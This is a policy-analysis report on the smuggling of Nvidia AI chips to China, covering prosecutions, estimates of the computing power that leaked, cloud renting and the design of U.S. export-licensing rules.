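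The dummies were used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December. A surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. Sun then allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant and answered the inspectors' questions. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether it succeeded.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. His plea makes the account of the dummy servers more credible, though a defendant awaiting sentence also has an incentive to help prosecutors. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is at large.

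### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. It became part of the case on 8 December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who is also at large. Prosecutors allege that he conspired with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. He allegedly financed purchases, arranged shipments, and ordered servers through his own companies to hide who they were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to the department's account in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

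Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Super Micro or Nvidia. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had called its business "legitimate and lawful" in November, and that Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting round its compliance process. Super Micro also said it had blocked Megaspeed as a customer from February 2025. The $510 million of servers went to China two to three months later. If any of them were for Megaspeed, the block failed because another company could place the order, which is also why the Entity List often fails.

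Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. A week earlier, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Congress he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. The company has since delayed a quarterly report while it examines possible export violations.

American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, before the servers left in spring 2025. Malaysia opened its own investigation in November 2026 into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported imported AI hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed announced an audit of its inventory, but an audit that only counts machines will not persuade many people after the events in the Super Micro warehouse.

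### Front companies in the United States

In three other cases, the suspects ran small companies in the United States. A company like this can buy chips from an American supplier without an export licence because the goods have not yet left the country.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the H100 and H200 chips that they exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. According to the Texas news site Covering Katy, Hao Global paid its North Carolina supplier $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million of chips reached China, through Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to the public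 broadcaster KEDT (2025). A supplier that checked its accounts might have questioned how it could pay for the order. Hao Global had received more than $50 million from China by wire transfer.

Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to have customers in the United States or in licence-free countries. Workers then relabelled the chips with the name of a fictitious company, and the export papers described them as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China. He also allegedly led discussions about what story might persuade the authorities to release detained equipment. Both men have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. It adds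 that many of the chips in the case were the model that Washington decided to allow into China the same day the department announced the charges.

The Florida case is much smaller. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with using a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a property deal, to buy Nvidia chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group sent 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is the generation before the H100, with a TPP of about 5,000, so the 400 chips had roughly the computing power of 126 H100s. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200s. A Tampa man has since pleaded guilty to export violations, according to Axelbank's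 *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (2026).

The third company was Greg Lui's Earthmade Computer, in California. Agents arrested Lui in October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries. The labels gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and the papers seemed to be in order when the servers left the United States. An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024.

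### An order that the sellers stopped

One alleged scheme delivered nothing. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, an American acting in the name of a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware firm. Exporting 600 of them to China required a licence because of the chips they contained. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

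The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes how the sale failed. Before a compliance review, English asked the seller to copy two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, into the emails. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip designer then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. In April 2024 English went back to the same seller with an order for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that order also failed.

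Prosecutors charged all three men in March 2026, more than two years after the first order collapsed. The seller and the chip designer spotted the problem without intelligence work, the seller by reading an email thread and the chip designer by trying to confirm that the customer was real.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore's prosecutors have treated the matter as fraud. By November 2026 they had charged five people with offences including fraud and money laundering (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*), and four companies, three of them in a group called Aperia, with false representation. The companies are allegedly linked to exports to Malaysia of servers that may contain Nvidia chips. The latest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 charges. Tom's Hardware reports that the purchases involved 917 servers. It is still unproven whether the servers went on to China.

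The case came to light through an American investigation into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had obtained restricted chips through countries such as Singapore. Suspicion had also grown because 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter went to Singapore. Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered to Singapore came to less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Customers had been using Singapore offices to pay for goods shipped elsewhere. The 22% therefore does not measure smuggling through Singapore, and the minister's figure does not show where the other goods ended up.

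Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over illegal exports of Super Micro servers to China. One of the nine worked for Nvidia, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the indictment covers 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, a newer model than any in the American cases, and that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. At eight chips per server, those 74 would contain 592 chips.

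### Transit countries and false buyers

The table covers all seven cases. Apart from the guilty pleas in the last column, everything in it is an allegation.

| Case | Goods and value | Transit countries | False statement | How it came to light | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia | To the maker's compliance staff, then to inspectors | Federal investigation | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw not guilty; Chang and Shao at large |
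| Hao Global and associates | At least $160 million of chips, about $50 million delivered | Singapore, Malaysia | In shipping papers; Gong's associates also misled sellers | Federal investigation; agents detained equipment | Hsu and company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan not guilty |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s delivered; $3.9 million received from China | Malaysia, Thailand | In contracts and export papers | Agents stopped two shipments | One guilty plea |
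| Earthmade Computer | Over $300 million of servers | Malaysia, Singapore | In export papers | Unclear | Lui charged |
| Thai orders | 750 servers for $170 million, then 500 more; none delivered | Thailand (planned) | In certificates to the seller | Checks by the seller and chip designer | Three people charged |
| Singapore | 917 servers in the latest charges | Malaysia | At purchase | American investigation | Five people and four companies charged |
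| Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 delivered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Nine people charged |

Prosecutors in the American cases name Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan as the transit countries. Exports of these chips to all four were licence-free at the time, though BIS extended the licence requirement to the first three in November 2026. This is limited evidence that smugglers chose these countries to avoid licensing, because most of the world was licence-free, and a smuggler choosing a port for its freight connections would probably have picked a country that was licence-free anyway.

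Vietnam borders China, but none of the routes named in the cases went through it. Exports of controlled AI chips to Vietnam have required a licence since the October 2023 rule, though BIS presumed approval. Licensing may have deterred smugglers, but a handful of cases cannot establish that.

In nearly all the cases, someone also lied before the goods reached the transit country. Prosecutors describe worse conduct than in the hypothetical Malaysian shipment, where an honest maker sells to a distributor who asks too few questions. Several of these schemes aimed to deceive the seller from the first order, and in the Super Micro case two of the alleged conspirators worked for the seller.

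### What a licence application might have exposed

If exports to Southeast Asia had required a licence in 2024, Super Micro would have had to apply, and BIS would have received the same false end-user records as the compliance staff. Officials would have had some advantages, because Liaw and Chang had no influence over them and they could have checked the buyer against the Megaspeed investigation already under way. But the buyer had real executives and a real warehouse, and it deceived auditors who visited in person. An official working from documents might well have approved the application, as officials approved most Cold War applications for exports to friendly countries after little or no scrutiny.

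Under a licence system, the Thai buyers would probably have failed. If a chip designer could not confirm that the end user existed, a licensing officer who tried would have had the same difficulty. The government would also have had a record of the attempt. Without that record, the men could return to the same firm within months under another name, and could have gone to a different seller that knew nothing about the first order.

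The people behind the American front companies were already breaking the law by exporting to China without a licence, and someone who describes AI chips as generic computer parts will not apply for a licence to ship them to Malaysia. Requiring one would mainly help officers at the port. In 2024, an officer who found correctly labelled H100s on their way to Malaysia had found nothing illegal unless there was evidence that the chips were going further. If a licence had been required, its absence would have been enough to stop the shipment. That could have helped officers stop Lui's servers, whose papers seemed valid. It would help much less with falsely described goods, because an officer would first have to open the box to find the chips.

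A licence can also come with inspections after delivery, but dummy servers would probably pass the kind of visit that American officials made to exported computers in the 1990s. The dummies did not work, so an inspector who insisted on switching some on would have exposed them. The warehouse was also a warning sign, because a genuine cloud company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers loses money every day they sit in boxes.

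### What prosecutions leave out

The headline values of the American cases add up to about $3.1 billion, including the full $2.5 billion of Super Micro orders and the undelivered $170 million Thai order. The goods that prosecutors specifically say reached China total about $860 million: $510 million from Super Micro, $300 million from Lui and $50 million from Hsu. Only Hsu's share and Sun's part in the Super Micro scheme rest on guilty pleas. EconoTimes reports that a judge has excluded key evidence in one of the five American cases.

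Dollar values are also only a rough measure of computing power. At the average price in the Thai order, about $227,000 a server, $510 million would buy about 2,250 servers, or 18,000 chips at eight to a server. The true number is probably lower, since Super Micro's servers held newer and more expensive chips. Even 9,000 chips could train a large AI model if one buyer used them together, but the charges do not establish how many buyers the chips went to.

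Detected schemes are unlikely to be typical. In the Thai case, Zheng allegedly discussed the chips' market value in China in a group chat, and later assured Kelly that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them. More careful smugglers leave less for investigators to find. Prosecutors also choose cases that they can prove against people they have some hope of arresting, so defendants in the United States and schemes involving American suppliers or banks are overrepresented. Prosecutors could easily miss a sale between two foreign dealers in a currency other than the dollar. Lawful leakage, such as a Chinese laboratory renting servers in Malaysia, does not appear in criminal records.

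The cases also become public long after the alleged smuggling. Lui's alleged shipments took place two to three years before his arrest, and most of the goods in the other American cases moved before mid-2025. The run of indictments in 2026 therefore reflects how hard investigators have been working recently and is poor evidence that smuggling rose that year.

After the Hao Global charges, Nvidia said that reviews were "strict" even for older chips on the second-hand market, but also that "millions of controlled GPUs are in service", according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). With that many in use, the 400 A100s in the Florida case would be a tiny fraction of the stock available to a dealer, and their resale would not appear in any maker's sales records.

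## Estimates of how much AI computing power leaks to China

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate so far. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Allegations by prosecutors and journalists cover less than half of the central figure, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Chinese companies probably rent at least as much computing power in other countries, which American export rules allowed until November 2026.

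Researchers measure this computing power in H100-equivalents, based on how fast a chip processes 8-bit numbers compared with an Nvidia H100. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

### Seizures, trade records and missing stock

The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit in June 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, in October. Both times, the shipping documents described the servers as ordinary components, and the servers were bound for another Asian country. Researchers would need to know what share of smuggled servers officers catch to estimate a total from seizures. Malaysia has required permits for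 shipping American AI chips only since 2025, so the lack of earlier seizures is not evidence that few chips passed through before then.

Very few chips appear by name in documents. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought over about six months. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records, and smugglers usually avoid naming them. Exports of these chips to Vietnam have needed a licence since late 2023, although some of the shipments through Vietnam may have been earlier.

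Mirror statistics point to a much larger trade. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Malaysian exporters have a reason to misdescribe controlled servers, but Chinese importers have much less reason to, because selling the servers is legal in China. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the mix of chips Epoch AI assumes for the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap could also have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a Malaysian-made server sold through Singapore can appear in only one of the two figures. Many servers also contain no AI chips.

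Researchers can also compare the number of chips a company has imported with the number found at its sites. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia accounted for only about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI counts these chips separately from the Super Micro servers because Megaspeed appears to be a different company from the Southeast Asian buyer in that indictment and to have had other suppliers.

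### Sellers' claims and the estimate for 2024

Some smugglers advertise online. For the Center for a New American Security study *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for chip listings. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the total would be about 98,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist did not rely on this number because some listings were probably fake and the largest sales are unlikely to take place on public websites.

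Grunewald and Fist's main estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. They assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, based on journalists' count of about 70, and between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller a year. Multiplying the low values gives about 7,800 chips, and the high values give 1.8 million. The geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, give roughly 118,000. They also allowed a 20% chance that cloud companies set up as fronts were smuggling in bulk. Their simulation produced a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

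The estimate depends far more on sales per seller, which are assumed to vary nearly sixtyfold, than on the number of sellers, which is assumed to vary fourfold. The paper's tally of press reports suggested that sellers averaged about 200 chips a year each, the bottom of the assumed range. At that rate, 75 sellers would sell 15,000 chips a year. The range extends much higher because reporters had found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips.

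Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that they focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably understated its difficulties. But the biggest schemes alleged since, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, look more like the bulk route, which they considered unlikely. Their 2023 estimate, which gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, was also too low.

Prices are a poor guide to how many chips are smuggled. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, whereas Epoch AI puts some resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In 2024 a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*. The lower rent in China suggests plentiful supply, but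 that supply could include the many A100s that Chinese companies bought legally before October 2022.

### Rebuilding Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI made two estimates, one based on chips that left the legitimate supply chain and one based on sales inside China. Four steps approximately reproduce the supply-chain estimate.

1. Add up the allegations. They come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents: 141,000 from Super Micro, 111,000 from Megaspeed and 30,000 from ten smaller cases.
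2. Allow for chips that did not reach China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers did, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoints leaves about 191,000.
3. Deduct 20% for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves 153,000.
4. Divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light, which Epoch AI puts at about 25%. The result is 612,000.

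Epoch AI's simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives a median of 530,000. Changing one assumption at a time in the simplified version shows which matters most.

| Assumption | Low and high values | Result in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 80% to 10% | 191,000 to 1,530,000 |
| Share of Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | None to all | 434,000 to 790,000 |
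| Share of Super Micro servers that reached China | Half to all | 499,000 to 725,000 |
| Accuracy of reports | 61% to 94% | 467,000 to 719,000 |

Varying the detection rate changes the result eightfold, while no other input doubles it. Epoch AI gives the rate's upper limit as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note, and using 60% would raise the lowest result to 255,000. The 25% rate is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which may have little in common with chip smuggling. A 25% rate implies about 459,000 undetected H100-equivalents, which would take roughly four more schemes the size of Super Micro's or about 260 the size of Hao Global's. Four more schemes that large would be hard to hide from Nvidia and its server makers, but hundreds of small ones might escape notice.

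The estimate from sales inside China is higher, with a median of 700,000, but it reuses Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about sellers. Epoch AI averaged the two simulations to get 660,000. It acknowledges that averaging raised the median and narrowed the range, so 500,000 to 700,000 is a fairer summary of its central result.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It added its own simulation for 2025 to Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024. The three estimates therefore share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. News of the Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000.

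A newer estimate is higher still. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough for roughly 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the computing power could be greater. Some of the difference between this estimate and Epoch AI's may be due to chips smuggled in 2026, which Epoch AI's does not cover.

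### China's other chips and American capacity

ChinaTalk's article also estimates the computing power that China obtained in other ways.

| Source | Median in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
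| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

In a companion article, ChinaTalk also estimated about 2.8 million by working backwards from the workloads of Chinese AI companies, though its author calls this the less precise of the two methods.

On these figures, smuggled chips made up a quarter of the computing power inside China. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 would raise that share to a third, meaning that smuggling added almost half to the computing power China had bought legally or made itself.

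If the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the smuggled chips equalled about 5% of American capacity. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That would make the American share around 14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone held around 5 million. Smuggling could therefore make a large difference to Chinese AI companies without bringing China close to the American total.

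H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure of usefulness. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China and sold there legally until April 2025, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, but it has fast memory and works well for running finished models. Chinese-made chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. Grunewald and Fist cite 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China, only two of which used Chinese chips for training. China's own production is also unlikely to replace smuggled chips soon. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that even on very generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

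### Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries abroad

In 2025 some exporters began to doubt that the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad, set by the headquarters test of October 2023, still applied. In January BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing, which moved part of the requirement to a different section of the regulations. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule, but it did not formally restore the old text.

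Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies then obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, BIS published guidance stating that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. Some Trump administration officials reportedly disagreed in private, believing the government had left a gap by accident.

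BIS has good evidence for its position that sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China need a licence. In its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), it wrote that it was maintaining a presumption of denial for these sales, which would make no sense if they needed no licence. Still, a company that read the regulations differently in 2025 may have acted in good faith, and BIS would have to decide whether to penalise it for past sales. No one has published a reliable count of the chips involved. Many of them probably stayed in data centres outside China, where their Chinese owners could use them remotely, so adding them to the estimates of remote access would count some chips twice.

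### Renting chips in third countries

Renting computing power was simpler, because BIS had left it outside the export rules in its 2009 and 2014 opinions. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models there and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

Larger companies sign long contracts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, about 37,500 H100-equivalents. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Chinese customers there often reserve capacity for five to seven years.

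ChinaTalk's estimate of about one million H100-equivalents is based on known projects, tender documents and an allowance for unreported deals. The largest uncertainty is a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range. King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted chips that their owners do not rent out and those that American AI laboratories use, leaving about 9 million that Chinese customers could in theory rent. Reported deals total around 670,000, which King considers closer to the true figure. Cloud companies could resolve much of this uncertainty, but the four largest American ones would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

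The Alibaba and ByteDance examples suggest that Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the objection is weak. Training needs fast connections between the chips, which are in the same building, while the engineers can be anywhere. A better reason to treat rented chips differently from smuggled ones is that the US government can order an American cloud company to cut off a customer but cannot switch off a server in Shenzhen.

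Some companies seem to use both smuggled chips and rented ones. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that American officials say Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, bought Blackwell systems and also rented foreign cloud capacity to train its models. Together, Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, King's figure of 670,000 rented chips and ChinaTalk's figures for the rest imply that smuggling and renting supply about 49% of China's AI computing power. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, similarly judges that they probably account for almost half.

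### Legal H200 sales and the incentive to smuggle

The case-by-case policy that BIS adopted for China in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and sets a separate limit on memory speed. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Exports of each product to China may not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Only shipments from the United States qualify, so re-exports from places such as Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

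A buyer that can get H200s legally has little reason to pay a smuggler for H100s, which calculate no faster and have less memory. But the rule does not cover Blackwell chips, and buyers with military ties still have no legal source. Smuggling of older chips will probably fall, and demand for smuggled versions of the newest ones will probably continue.

The H20 offers partial evidence that legal supply can replace some smuggling, provided that China also allows the imports. After the US restricted the chip in April 2025, Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in about three months, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The B200 was the most popular smuggled chip during those months, so the arrival of a better product may explain some of the surge. When the US relaxed the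 restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. China then limited H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

The potential legal trade is large. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank. That is about three times Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that the company was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers. King reports that licences are capped at 75,000 chips per customer, so filling all the orders would take at least 27 customers. However, there seems to be no reliable public figure for how many H200s have arrived.

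### The dispute over scale

Nvidia long maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang repeated this in May 2025, the same month the Super Micro defendants were allegedly sending hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers to China. One of those defendants and the owner of Hao Global have since pleaded guilty, so the claim no longer holds. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, because evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for restricting its exports to more countries. According to Grunewald, Nvidia opened an investigation in November 2026 into Huang's ties to a senior executive at Megaspeed, which makes Huang an unreliable witness about that company.

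Those who think leakage is large have interests too. Grunewald and Fist used their estimate to argue for a bigger BIS budget and new reporting rules. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* says evasion is probably more common than suspected, because analysts underestimate how smugglers combine tactics. It also proposes new controls on distributors and freight companies. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, but the evidence for hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips is much less direct than for tens of thousands.

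Nvidia's technical argument is stronger than its denial. The company calls building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition", and it does not service restricted chips in China. If many smuggled servers break down or end up scattered among small buyers, chip counts overstate what China gets from them. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair the equipment. The shortage of support would matter most in large training clusters, where one faulty server can interrupt work on thousands of chips, and least for a company that runs finished models on a few machines.

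## Three designs for licensing AI chips beyond a country list

Since January 2025 the US government has written three sets of rules that go further than the October 2023 country list, partly to stop AI chips from leaking through licence-free countries. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 but never enforced it. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required permission for nearly every export. A narrower rule has been in force since 19 November 2026.

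### A data centre in Johor and the limits in H100s

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company is equipping a data centre in Johor with 6,000 H100s, in 750 servers. It plans to rent 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI company over the internet and the rest to Malaysian customers. Under the October 2023 rule, it could buy all of them without a licence and rent them to anyone for any purpose except a few prohibited uses, such as weapons work.

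At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the hall has 94.8 million TPP (6,000 × 15,800), of which the Chinese customer would use 31.6 million. The March 2026 draft used the GB300 as its unit, a newer Nvidia chip that performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 60,000 (15,000 × 4), or 3.8 times an H100's. On 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalents, a GB300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

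| Rule | What the limit decides | Limit | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | When an exporter must notify BIS of a small-order shipment | 3.2 million TPP | 3.2 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 200 |
| Diffusion Rule | How much one buyer can get in a year without a licence | 26.9 million TPP | 26.9 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule | When a buyer's declaration in an allied country must go to BIS | 253 million TPP | 253 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 16,000 |
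| Diffusion Rule | How much BIS would license for one country in 2025–27 | 790 million TPP | 790 million ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule | How much one validated company could have in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, then 320,000 |
| March 2026 draft | Which orders get a simple review | 1,000 GB300s | 1,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 3,800 |
| March 2026 draft | When the host government must be involved | 200,000 GB300s | 200,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760,000 |
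| November 2026 rule | How much a data centre can provide to Chinese firms without a licence | 12 million TPP | 12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 |

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send data-centre AI chips to any country, then exempted many buyers. The largest exemption covered companies located and headquartered in 18 allied or partner countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the UK. These buyers had to declare that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries.

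Malaysia was in neither group, so the Johor company would have had three ways to get its chips. It could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year under the exception for small orders, applied for a licence for all 6,000, or asked BIS to approve it as a "validated end user".

The small-order exception required the exporter to sell directly to the company that would own the chips, which ruled out sales through distributors. The shipment of 800 H100s in the report's first example was less than half the limit, but it would have needed a licence because it went through a distributor. BIS also added up a buyer's orders from all exporters, so a buyer could not avoid the limit by splitting an order between suppliers.

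Splitting the purchase between buyers was more promising. BIS defined the buyer as the entity that owned the chips, and did not provide for counting sister companies together when it explained the exception. Four companies with 1,500 H100s each could have filled the Johor hall in one year. Each would have had to sign a declaration, which BIS would have received within 30 days of the shipment. An analyst might then have noticed four new companies at one address, but the servers would already have left. At 1,700 chips per company, smugglers who wanted 100,000 H100s a year would have needed 59 front companies.

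If the company applied for a licence, officials would see the buyer and the purchase order before anything was shipped. BIS would presume approval until it had licensed chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s for Malaysia, then refuse further applications. The Johor hall would use 12% of that allowance, so eight halls of its size would use nearly all of it. BIS could double the allowance if the Malaysian government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

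Malaysia's total could far exceed the country allowance, because validated companies had separate allowances and several could operate in the same country. Cloud companies from the United States and the 18 partner countries could seek a single approval for data centres almost anywhere, if they put no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one country outside that group. For Google, which held about 5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, 7% would be 350,000, seven times the country allowance. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

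Smugglers could have exploited these installed-base thresholds because chips no longer counted once their owner had lost, damaged, moved or resold them. A company could have secretly sent 1,000 chips to China, reported them as broken and bought 1,000 replacements without raising its count, unless officials inspected the scrap.

BIS gave two main reasons for the rule. It wanted to see where chips were going and who would use them, because Chinese companies had been buying through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also wanted the largest clusters of chips, which companies need to train the most advanced models, to be in low-risk countries. It set the allowances for validated companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected leading models to require. The limits were therefore better suited to the second aim than to preventing smuggling, since a company far below its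 limit could still send every chip to China.

BIS could restrict renting through conditions on the Johor company's licence, but the conditions it described for the small-order exception did not stop a buyer from renting chips to Chinese customers. Under the exception, the company could have bought 1,700 H100s and rented them all out, more than twice what the November 2026 rule allows without a licence.

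### Why the Diffusion Rule was never enforced

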